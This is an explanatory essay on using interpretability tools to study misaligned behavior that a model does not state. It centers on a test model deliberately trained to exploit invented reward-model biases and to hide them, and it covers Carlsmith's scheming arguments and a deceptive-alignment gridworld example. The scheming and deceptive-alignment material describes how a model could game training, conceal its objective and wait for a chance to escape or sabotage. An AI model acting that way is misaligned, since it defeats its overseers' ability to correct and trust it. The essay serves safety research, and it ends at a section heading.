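# What interpretability shows about the internal computation behind misaligned behavior that a model does not state

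## Three accounts of unstated misaligned behavior, and what each predicts

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. Researchers use it to study misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that departs from what a model's developers and users intend. A language model can misbehave without explaining why in its answer, and even when it writes out its reasoning at length, it can leave out the real cause. Finding that cause then requires examining the network's internal state.

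*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The paper is mostly by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In the example, a user asks for some top law schools. The model names five, then reminds the user to call 9-1-1 immediately if they ever witness a crime. The user hadn't mentioned crime, and the model doesn't explain why it brought it up.

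The reminder is odd but harmless, and researchers know roughly where it came from because they trained the model to have a flaw of this kind. Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement. The model writes answers, something scores them, and training changes the network so that high-scoring answers become more likely. People can't score every answer, so developers train another model, the **reward model**, to imitate human judgments and score the answers. A **reward-model bias** is a flaw that makes a reward model score some irrelevant trait of an answer too highly. Anthropic gives the example of a reward model that favors chocolate in recipes, even in one for an omelette.

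Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, invented a list of such biases and used them to build a test model, which has a deliberate flaw so that researchers can try out their methods on it. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on made-up documents that presented the biases as real, then trained it to exploit most of them. One invented bias is that reward models prefer answers on legal topics that tell the user to call 9-1-1. The documents described this bias, but training never rewarded the model for acting on it, which makes it a held-out bias. The researchers also deliberately trained the model not to mention the biases, by penalizing it when it did.

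A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. It produces each token in a **forward pass**, which is one run of the network from the input to the next token, with no text written in between. During that run, the network's layers produce long vectors of numbers called activations. A **chain of thought** is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. It spans many forward passes, and people can read it. Something is **unverbalized** when it is present in the model's internal state but absent from both the answer and the chain of thought.

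A model can leave part of its computation unstated without concealing it. For example, Lindsey and colleagues use a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A network could reach "Austin" through an internal state that represents Texas without writing "Texas" in its output, and nobody would call that deception. Most of what any network computes goes unstated. The law-school reminder is worth a closer look only because the unstated part might be an objective that the model's users would reject.

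### Habit, standing goal, strategy

At least three explanations could account for what happens inside the model when it adds the reminder, and they differ in how complex a mechanism they require.

The simplest account is a **learned habit**, a direct link from a cue to a response with no representation of a goal in between. A representation is a pattern in the activations that stands for some content and that later layers can use. On this account, legal vocabulary plus the end of a list directly triggers a public-safety reminder. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, thinks it plausible that a chatbot trained on short user requests gets much of its reward from local heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention. He calls such behavior "sphex-ish", after a wasp known for repeating its nesting routine whether or not it makes sense.

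A **standing goal representation** is an internal representation of an objective that is active across inputs and influences the response when the context allows. On this account, something like "what reward models score highly" is active even while the user asks about soup or spreadsheets, but it usually has no effect because nothing in the context is relevant to it. When law comes up, it combines with the legal context and pushes the answer toward mentioning 9-1-1. The model has a goal on this account, but the goal biases the answer without any deliberation.

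**On-the-spot strategic computation** requires more. The network must compute intermediate steps for the situation at hand that represent options or consequences, and use them to select an action. For the law-school answer, it would have to represent something like "add the reminder" and "stop here", predict a score for at least one of them, and choose by that prediction. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the classic description of such a system, an optimizer that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that do well by an objective explicitly represented within the system. Strategic computation in the looser sense can consist of a single comparison between two options.

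Carlsmith has a toy calculation that bears on whether this reasoning could fit into a single forward pass, though he made it to estimate how much scheming would reduce a model's performance. He imagines a network of 1,000 layers with fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input, and supposes that a piece of instrumental reasoning takes at least ten steps, or about 0.1% of those available. He calls the estimate initial and hazy, and his imaginary network is much deeper than GPT-4, which he says is rumored to have about 120 layers. Still, the arithmetic alone doesn't seem to rule out short calculations. Longer ones would probably have to continue in written text, where they would no longer be unverbalized.

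The accounts can all be true of one model. In the Dallas example, a memorized link from "Dallas" to "Austin" could operate alongside the route through Texas, with both making "Austin" a more likely answer. Misbehavior can work the same way. Training that repeatedly rewards chocolate in recipes could build a direct link from recipes to chocolate while also strengthening a general tendency to please reward models. So it makes more sense to ask how much each mechanism contributes to a given behavior than to ask which one produces it.

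### Having, representing and reasoning from a goal

A lot of confusion here comes from the word "goal", which people use for three different things.

In the weakest sense a model *has* a goal if it acts as though it did. Marks and colleagues define an objective this way: a model has one if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across a wide variety of settings, including settings that training never covered. They say outright that their definition doesn't require the model to represent the objective internally. The condition about new settings does real work. Without it the definition would be close to empty, for a reason that Hubinger and colleagues explain with a bottle cap. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't trying to. One can always write down an objective that it maximizes, for instance

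*O* = 1 if the system does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise.

Any object, even a brick, can be described as perfectly optimizing for whatever it does. An objective inferred from behavior, which Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioral objective, is therefore informative only if we can use it to predict cases we haven't yet seen.

The claim that a model *represents* a goal is about the inside of the network, and it is easy to get wrong. The test model has read many documents about reward-model biases, so it has some representation of them, but this could be plain knowledge rather than a goal. Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two ways a network can take in the objective that its training rewards. It can internalize the objective, so that the network itself aims at it, or it can merely model the objective as a fact about the world. Finding a representation of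 the objective doesn't show which has happened. To show that the network has internalized the objective, one has to show that the representation helps select what the model writes.

A model *reasons from* a goal when it uses the goal to work out what to do. Hubinger and colleagues call a goal in this role the mesa-objective, the criterion that a learned optimizer uses to choose between possible outputs. They insist that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs internally, and that input-output behavior can't establish this. They also concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives they worry about. That uncertainty applies to a standing goal representation, which is more than a heuristic fixed in advance because it contains an objective, but isn't an optimizer because it involves no search.

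A habit can at most give a model a goal in the behavioral sense, meaning that the model acts as if it had one. With a standing representation, the network also contains a goal that affects its behavior. Only strategic computation involves reasoning from such a goal.

### What to look for

The accounts predict different findings when researchers examine the model's internals. Here, "suppressing" a representation means subtracting it from the activations while the model runs and seeing what changes.

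| | Learned habit | Standing goal representation | On-the-spot strategic computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the relevant representation is active | When the cue is present | Across inputs, including those where it changes nothing | When there is a choice to make; the steps are computed afresh for each situation |
| Whether behavior extends to held-out cases | Only to cases that resemble the trained ones | Yes, wherever the model connects the case with the objective | Yes, including to situations that no training document describes, if the calculation favors it |
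| What suppressing the representation does | There is no goal to suppress; removing the cue stops that one response | Weakens many unrelated behaviors that serve the same objective | Removing the goal disrupts the choice; altering a predicted consequence changes it in a predictable direction |
| Whether intermediate states stand for options or consequences | No | Not necessarily; the objective and the context are enough | Yes |
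| Whether behavior shifts when the believed payoff shifts | No | Only if the new belief changes what the objective favors | Yes, even if only the stakes change |

The three accounts predict different activity in the law-school answer. If the reminder is a habit, the relevant activity should appear when the conversation turns to law and be absent when someone asks about soup. A standing representation of reward-model biases should be present for the soup question too. Strategic computation should appear around the point of decision, which in this answer is the line break after the sentence about job placement, where the model could have stopped. But chats share a recognizable format of user and assistant turns, which is itself a cue. Something active in every chat could therefore be a standing goal, or it could be a response to the format that has no further effect.

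The 9-1-1 bias was held out, so no training example rewarded the model for this particular reminder. This is evidence against a narrow habit but not a broad one. The model did learn to exploit a preference for answers that encourage voting when politics comes up, and a habit of adding civic advice could have spread from politics to law. A better test uses a bias that resembles nothing in training, or one that is first described in the prompt. Marks and colleagues use the second case to explain what they mean by a model that is sycophantic toward reward models. Such a model adopts the preferred behavior when told about a new preference at run time, whereas a model that has only learned the rewarded behaviors does not. They borrow a term from philosophy and call its desire *de dicto*, meaning that it aims at whatever reward models rate highly because they rate it highly, and not merely at specific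 things they happen to favor, such as chocolate and civic reminders.

Subtracting the representation of reward-model biases separates habit from the other two accounts fairly well. A habitual reminder should persist, while one driven by a standing goal should become rarer. A strategic reminder should also become rarer, because the calculation behind it would lose its objective. To tell a standing goal from strategy, researchers would need to find and alter a state later in the computation, such as one that represents "this will score well", and check whether the model's choice changes with it.

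Such a state differs from an ordinary intermediate step. A representation of emergency services that forms before the model writes "call 9-1-1" would be intermediate, but it would represent the content of the reminder rather than an alternative the model passed over or what the reminder would achieve.

The payoff test is the most informative of the five tests, but also the easiest to get wrong. If we tell the model that reward models now penalize safety reminders, a model acting from habit would still include the reminder. A strategic model should drop it, but so might a model with a standing goal of pleasing reward models, because the message changes what they reward. Telling the model instead that no reward model will ever score this conversation separates these two cases. It removes the reason for pleasing reward models without changing what they reward. A strategic model that cares about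 its score should drop the reminder, while a model with a standing goal should keep it, because no step in its computation depends on being scored. Even this version can mislead if training included similar announcements, because a model can learn to behave differently out of habit when told that nobody is scoring.

### Why this matters for scheming

Law-school reminders are of little concern, but the distinction matters because of scheming, which broadly means misbehavior chosen for its strategic consequences. Carlsmith uses the word more narrowly. He starts from training-gaming, where a model understands how its training works and deliberately tries to score well in it. Some training-gamers would value the score for its own sake, like an employee who just loves good performance reviews. Schemers want the score because it later helps them gain power for themselves or for other AIs, like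 an employee who wants good reviews to get a raise.

By this definition, the test model wouldn't be a schemer even if every prediction in the strategic column came true, because its objective is to get high scores from reward models and nothing in its training made those scores a means to a further goal. It represents one part of scheming, an objective that the model does not disclose.

Scheming adds dependence on a calculation. Carlsmith argues that a schemer's good behavior has to depend on the model's conclusion that behaving well serves its power, and that the model has to be ready to stop when it no longer does. The habits that produce the good behavior therefore can't be completely hard-coded.

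A toy example from Hubinger and colleagues illustrates the payoff row of the table. It shows what they call deceptive alignment, which requires an objective that extends beyond the next training update, some model of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will eventually end. An agent moves around a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Only the first two of its five episodes are training. If the agent heads for B immediately, training replaces its objective, and it visits B only once in total. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its objective and visits B in the remaining three episodes. So it goes to A during training and appears well behaved. If the agent instead believed that all five episodes were training, it would expect no visits to B from going to A every time and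 one from going to B immediately, so the same objective and reasoning would lead it to go to B.

It also explains why more testing helps against bad habits but may not help against schemers. Enough varied prompts will probably include the cue that triggers a bad habit, but a schemer that recognizes a test has a reason to pass it. Evidence from inside the network is attractive because it doesn't depend on the model misbehaving during a test.

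Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is trained by standard methods, somewhat better than human-level, aware of its situation and coherently goal-directed. A goal-directed model, in his sense, makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. He assumes goal-directedness so that he can proceed with his argument, and says that the assumption isn't innocuous. Interpretability can test it. If the misbehavior of real models turned out to be entirely habit, his estimate wouldn't apply to them, though that wouldn't make it wrong.

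Carlsmith also breaks a schemer's extra reasoning into parts. The model has to conclude that doing well in training serves its long-term goal, and it has to keep checking whether the moment has come to escape or take over. If it sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it also has to plan the sabotage and avoid getting caught. The checking may have to recur, which would give researchers repeated chances to observe it, but the model could reach the initial conclusion once and store it. Carlsmith raises the possibility that training might then fix the stored conclusion in place and remove the goal that led to it. The model would then be behaving well out of habit, and a search for strategic computation behind that behavior would correctly find none.

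## How features, attribution graphs, probes and text descriptions of activations are made

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector of numbers. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it, so a late layer receives the original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. This running sum at each token is called the **residual stream**.

A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. It computes an attention pattern, a set of weights for how much to take from each earlier token, and adds a mixture of those tokens' information to the current token's stream. The MLP works on one token at a time. It passes the token's vector through many simple units called neurons and adds the result back to the token's stream. Before each part, the model normalizes the vector, which means rescaling it to a standard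 size. After the last layer, the model computes a score called a **logit** for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to write it next.

Anyone who can run the model on their own hardware can record these vectors. Interpreting them is harder, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) starts from two hypotheses about why. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of possible activations. The superposition hypothesis adds that the network represents more concepts than the vector has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. These directions interfere slightly with each other, but this causes few problems when only a few concepts are active at once. If both hypotheses are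 roughly right, researchers should be able to recover the directions by searching for a very large dictionary of them in which a combination of only a few entries approximates any one activation.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied SAEs to small models such as Pythia-70M. Templeton and colleagues scaled them up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model.

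What goes in is an activation **x**, which Templeton and colleagues took from the residual stream halfway through the model. An encoder computes how active each feature *i* is:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · **x** + *c*ᵢ)

The dot product measures how far **x** points along the feature's encoder vector **e**ᵢ, *c*ᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the active features:

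**x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Each **d**ᵢ is a feature's decoder vector, and **b** is another learned offset. When researchers call a feature a direction, they usually mean its decoder vector. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over a large collection of activations:

*L* = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖

The term on the left is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The term on the right is the sparsity penalty, and the constant λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild each activation from thousands of features at once, and there would be no reason for any of them to correspond to a recognizable concept. The penalty includes the length ‖**d**ᵢ‖ because otherwise the SAE could halve every *f*ᵢ and double every **d**ᵢ, which would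 halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

The penalty also lowers the values of features that really are active, a side effect that *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes as shrinkage. Partly for this reason, many variants now exist. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) mentions some that keep only the *k* most active features and others that use JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

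Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any given token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations (guessing the average activation every time would explain 0%), so they missed up to 35%. The larger SAEs also had many unused features. In the largest, about 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

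Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers run a lot of text through the model and look at the passages where the feature is most active. For feature 31164353 in the largest SAE, the top passages all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, so that became its label. Templeton and colleagues then had Claude 3 Opus rate how well such labels fit the text at many tokens, from 0 (completely irrelevant) to 3 (the feature "cleanly identifies the activating text"). They also checked whether changing a feature's activity changed the model's output in a way that matched the label.

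To label a feature, researchers also look at which output tokens it makes more likely. They find these tokens by comparing the feature's decoder vector with the vectors that the model uses to compute logits. This works best for features in late layers, close to the output. Features in middle layers tend to be more abstract, and labeling them takes more judgment. Every label is someone's summary of a sample of text, even if it sounds like the name of a part of the model.

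### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE identifies the features present at one layer, but not how they were computed or how they affect later layers. Tracing this is difficult because MLP neurons combine their inputs nonlinearly. A **transcoder** imitates an MLP by using sparse features to predict the MLP's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace how one feature contributes to another through the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built on that work with a cross-layer version.

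In a **cross-layer transcoder**, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Write **x**(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ and **ŷ**(ℓ) for the predicted MLP output. The feature activities **a**(ℓ) and the prediction are

**a**(ℓ) = JumpReLU(*E*(ℓ) **x**(ℓ))

**ŷ**(ℓ) = *D*(1→ℓ) **a**(1) + *D*(2→ℓ) **a**(2) + … + *D*(ℓ→ℓ) **a**(ℓ)

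where *E* and *D* are matrices that hold the encoder and decoder vectors. As with an SAE, training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, here summed over all layers.

Cross-layer transcoders keep attribution graphs short because each feature can write to many layers. Models often repeat and strengthen the same information over several layers. An ordinary transcoder needs a new feature each time, whereas a cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature for the whole chain. On one prompt about a capital city, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path from input to output of 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. However, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that this shortening can make a real multi-step computation look like a single step.

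The method takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model, would take roughly 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Their largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and its normalized reconstruction error was about 22%.

Replacing a model's MLPs with the transcoder's predictions changes the model's output too much, because small errors at one layer throw off the next. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the modified network picked the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local replacement model", which is valid for one prompt only. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between each real MLP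 output and the transcoder's prediction. They then add these differences to the predictions as constants, so the replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt.

They also fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at the values recorded in the original run, because both depend nonlinearly on the activations. Attention weights come from comparing the vectors at two tokens, and normalization divides by the size of the whole vector, so the effect of any one feature would otherwise depend on everything else in the stream. Once these are fixed, the steps between one feature and the next involve only addition and multiplication by constants. Each feature's input is then a sum, and researchers can calculate how much each source contributed. However, the graph shows what information attention moved but not why the model attended there. In a multiple-choice question, for example,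 the graph may show only that the answer "B" came from the "B" in the list of options.

An **attribution graph** is the diagram of these contributions for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each layer and token, the output logits, and **error nodes**, which represent the parts of the MLP outputs that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what produced the errors.

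Every edge has a weight. For a source feature *s* and a later feature *t* it is

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*ₛ × Σ **d**ₛ(ℓ)ᵀ *J*(ℓ) **e**ₜ

with the sum running over the layers ℓ that *s* writes to before reaching *t*. To read the formula, start with *a*ₛ, how active the source is. Its decoder vector **d**ₛ(ℓ) is what it adds at layer ℓ. The matrix *J*(ℓ) describes how that addition travels to the target's layer and token through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. The encoder vector **e**ₜ determines how strongly the target responds to what arrives. If source and target sit at the same token and attention plays no part, *J*(ℓ) leaves the vector unchanged, and the weight is just the source's activity times the dot product of what it writes with what the target reads. With ordinary transcoders the sum has a single term, which is how *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026)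 computes it for a model that also processes images.

In this made-up example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and we consider only two features and one error node. One feature is active for Texas. The other makes the token "Austin" more likely, so researchers would usually label it "say Austin".

| Source | Target | Source activity | Weight per unit | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
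| Texas | say Austin | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Error node | say Austin | fixed | fixed | 1 |
| say Austin | "Austin" logit | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Texas | "Austin" logit | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

The "say Austin" feature receives 2 + 1 = 3. Suppose its JumpReLU threshold is 1.5. Since 3 is above the threshold, the feature's activation is 3. The logit then receives 3 + 1 = 4.

Removing the Texas feature lowers the logit from 4 to 0, although the edges suggest it would fall only to 1. Texas contributes 1 to the logit directly and another 2 through "say Austin". Without Texas, "say Austin" receives only 1, from the error node, which is below its threshold, so it switches off and the logit drops to 0. The graph accounts exactly for the run it was built from, but it only approximates what happens when something changes. Researchers therefore treat attribution graphs as hypotheses and test them on the original model.

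A real graph has far more nodes than this, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Researchers therefore **prune** it, keeping the nodes and edges that matter most for the output. Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that the ones entering each node sum to 1. They then score each node by adding up the strengths of all its paths to the output, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges. If *A* is the matrix of rescaled edges, this sum over paths of every length is

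*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

In the example, the edges into the logit become 0.75 from "say Austin" and 0.25 from Texas. The edges into "say Austin" become ⅔ from Texas and ⅓ from the error node. Texas therefore scores 0.25 + 0.75 × ⅔ = 0.75, the same as "say Austin", even though its direct edge to the logit is a third as strong. The error node scores 0.25.

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that carry about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. They call these thresholds arbitrary. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

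That can still be hundreds of nodes, so a person groups similar features by hand into **supernodes**. On a prompt about the acronym of a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", three separate features responded to the word "digital" in different forms. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated all three as one. The simple diagrams in papers usually show supernodes, and the choice of groups is partly subjective. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes and displays these graphs for models with available transcoders, so other researchers can build them without Anthropic's internal tools.

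### Linear probes

A **linear probe** is much simpler and cheaper. Researchers decide in advance what property they want to detect, such as whether the model is lying, and train a classifier to detect it from an activation:

*p* = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probe takes the dot product of the activation with a learned direction **w**, adds an offset *b*, and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. If the network represents the property along a direction, a probe should be able to find that direction.

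To train a probe, researchers need two sets of examples that differ in the property. For lying, they might record activations while a model follows an instruction to give false answers and while it answers the same questions truthfully. Training then adjusts **w** and *b* so that the score is close to 1 on the lies and close to 0 on the truthful answers. A cruder method skips the training and sets **w** to the average activation on one set minus the average on the other. Either way, the probe learns whatever separates the two sets. If the lies in the training data are longer, it may measure length instead, so researchers try to match the examples in every respect except the property.

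A probe gives a score for each token. To judge a whole response, researchers usually combine the scores, for instance by taking the average or maximum, and the choice of method can change the results.

The most common measure of a probe's quality is the **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of lies that the probe flags against the share of truthful answers that it flags by mistake, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every lie scores higher than every truthful answer. If three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four truthful answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about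 0.83.

A probe with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. An alarm needs a threshold, and because almost everything it monitors is harmless, that threshold must produce few false alarms. Researchers therefore often fix the **false-positive rate**, say at 1%. They set the threshold so that 1% of truthful answers score above it, then report the share of lies that do. Suppose all lies get the same middling score, 98% of truthful answers score below it, and the other 2% score far above it. The AUROC is high, at 0.98. But a threshold that only 1% of truthful answers exceed must fall within the scores of that top 2%, which are all higher than the lies' score, so the probe catches no lies.

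Even a 1% false-positive rate may be too high, because it means 10,000 false alarms for every million innocent conversations. The rate also holds only for text similar to what the researchers used to set the threshold. On other kinds of text, the same threshold might flag far more or far fewer innocent conversations.

### Natural language autoencoders

A probe can only detect a property that somebody thought to look for. SAE features don't have this restriction, but each one needs a label, and the dictionary might lack the concept that matters. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, try to avoid these problems by having a language model describe the activation in ordinary text.

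A **natural language autoencoder** (NLA) consists of two language models, both initialized as copies of the model under study. One of them, the **verbalizer**, receives a fixed prompt with instructions to describe an activation. At one position in that prompt, the researchers replace the usual token vector with the rescaled activation. The verbalizer then generates a description of up to about 500 tokens, without access to the text that produced the activation.

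The **reconstructor** has to reproduce the original activation from the description alone. It consists of the model's layers up to the one where the researchers recorded the activation, followed by a learned linear transformation plus an offset, which turns the vector at the last token into the reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, explains that nobody knows what an activation actually encodes, so there are no correct descriptions to compare against. The researchers instead count a description as good if another model can recover the activation from it.

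Writing **h** for the activation, *z* for the description and *R*(*z*) for the reconstruction, the loss is the average of

‖**h** − *R*(*z*)‖²

Training the reconstructor on this loss is ordinary supervised learning, since the right answer is known. The verbalizer is harder to train because it samples words, which can't be adjusted smoothly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning. In their NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards. They train the two models together, but within each step they treat the reconstructor as fixed when computing the verbalizer's reward.

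The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. The verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle develop a code that people can't read, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues address this mostly with a "warm start" before reinforcement learning. They have Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model would need to be "thinking about" to predict the next words. They then train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. During reinforcement learning, a penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from readable text. The warm start teaches the verbalizer another model's guesses about what an activation contains, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

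They measure reconstruction by the **fraction of variance explained** (FVE), on the same scale as for the SAE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the NLA) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA reduces it to 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start alone typically reaches an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After reinforcement learning, the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so progress slows over time. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 chips.

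A high FVE shows that the description as a whole carries a lot of information about the activation. It doesn't show that any particular sentence is true, and NLA descriptions do contain invented details. They are also slow to produce, because each one takes hundreds of tokens. They are practical for selected parts of a transcript but not for monitoring all of a model's traffic. A probe is far better suited to that.

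### Steering, inhibition and whether the model uses what it contains

All four tools take readings. To find out whether a reading has anything to do with the model's behavior, researchers change the activation and see what happens. In **steering**, they add a vector **v** to the activation during the forward pass:

**x** → **x** + α**v**

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. The vector **v** can be the decoder vector of an SAE feature, the direction of a probe, or the difference between the activations on two prompts, such as one that tells the model it is being tested and a matched one that doesn't. With an NLA, researchers can also edit the description, such as by changing "rewarded" to "penalized", run the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and use the difference between the two results as **v**.

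**Inhibition** weakens or reverses a feature that is already active. If the feature has activity *f* and decoder vector **d**, researchers can multiply its activity by a factor *M* by adding (*M* − 1)*f***d** to the activation. Setting *M* = 0 removes the feature, and *M* = −1 reverses its direction while keeping its strength. In the Dallas example, setting the Texas feature to −1 times its usual value would take the "Austin" logit from 4 to −1. Ameisen and colleagues often need negative factors to get a clear change in the output. They suspect this is because their features capture only part of the mechanism, so removing a feature leaves the rest in place.

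Each cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so adding the change separately at every layer could count it twice, since the change at layer 3 may already result from the one at layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate the changed MLP outputs once, hold them at those values over a chosen range of layers, and let the model run normally from there, except that its attention patterns stay fixed. They usually try several ranges and report the one with the largest effect, which makes the effects look somewhat stronger than an arbitrary choice of range would.

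Some of these tests are also easy to pass. Suppose that in a graph, feature A activates feature B, B activates C, and C makes some token more likely. When researchers inhibit A, B's activation falls almost automatically, because the edge from A to B is a direct linear effect and the attention patterns are the same as when they built the graph. Researchers learn more from whether C's activation and the token's probability also fall.

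This effort is needed because information can be present in a network without affecting what it does. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on its activations could probably predict many of the later numbers, but that wouldn't show that the model was planning them. The paper also cites earlier work showing that probes can detect information the model never uses. An SAE feature or an NLA description can likewise reflect unused information. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into features for deception, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

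Interventions give stronger evidence, but neither steering nor inhibition is conclusive alone. Steering shows that the model's behavior changes when researchers push its activations along a direction. But the push may be far larger than any that occurs naturally, and part of the effect may come from disrupting the computation in general. To check for this, researchers compare the effect with that of an equally large push in a random direction. Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar check, multiplying the features they suspected were involved in planning by five and then doing the same to randomly chosen ones. Inhibition tests more directly what the model was using at the time, but it can miss a cause, because blocking one of two routes to the same answer may change very little even if the model was using both.

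## The circuits of a model trained to please flawed reward models

The test model that tells people asking about law schools to call 9-1-1 is well suited to these tools because its makers know how they trained it. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues described the training. Two weeks later, Lindsey and colleagues published attribution graphs for three of the model's answers, one each about a poem, law schools and soup.

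### How the model learned about the biases

Marks and colleagues started with ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku, which already worked as a chatbot. They had a larger model write 522,670 documents set in a fictional world, including blog posts, paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs. In that world, an Oxford team examines more than 500 reward models from 20 companies and publishes a list in *Nature* of the models' systematic errors in December 2024.

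Most of the 52 biases are trivial. Reward models supposedly favor camelCase names for Python variables, a country's population in parentheses after its name, and movie recommendations whenever a movie comes up. A few biases could do harm, such as one against answers that tell people to see a doctor. The documents stress that users don't want any of this, so a model that acts on the biases has not been misinformed about what people like.

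One bias described in the fictional documents would give a model a reason to keep quiet about all the others. According to the documents, a follow-up study found that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behavior.

After training on the documents, the model gave the correct answers on a multiple-choice quiz about the material an average probability of 90%, compared with 42% for ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its behavior barely changed, partly because Marks and colleagues had put a special tag in front of every document to stop the model from reciting such documents unprompted. When they left the tag out, training on the documents alone made the model exploit the biases more often.

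The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. To get the examples, Marks and colleagues instructed the document-trained model to maximize its reward-model score and to plan each answer in a hidden scratchpad. They then deleted the instructions and the scratchpad, and trained the model on the bare questions and answers, about 74,000 pairs. (The deletion failed in 44 of them.) The model almost never saw the written reasoning about reward models that had produced the answers, so it had to learn to give the same answers without writing a plan first. It could do that by carrying out some of the planning internally or by learning shortcuts from question to answer, and either would have met the training objective.

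The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which three quarters of the prompts were ordinary questions and the rest were written by another model to trick the test model into revealing its objective. The reward for exploiting biases ranged from 0 to 2 points per answer, while the reward for secrecy ranged from −5 to 5, so the model lost more points by confessing than it could gain by exploiting biases in the same answer. On new prompts designed to trick it, the model discussed the biases in 39% of its responses before this stage and 3% afterwards, and human review suggested that the true figure after training was even lower.

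### Why exploiting held-out biases suggests a general objective

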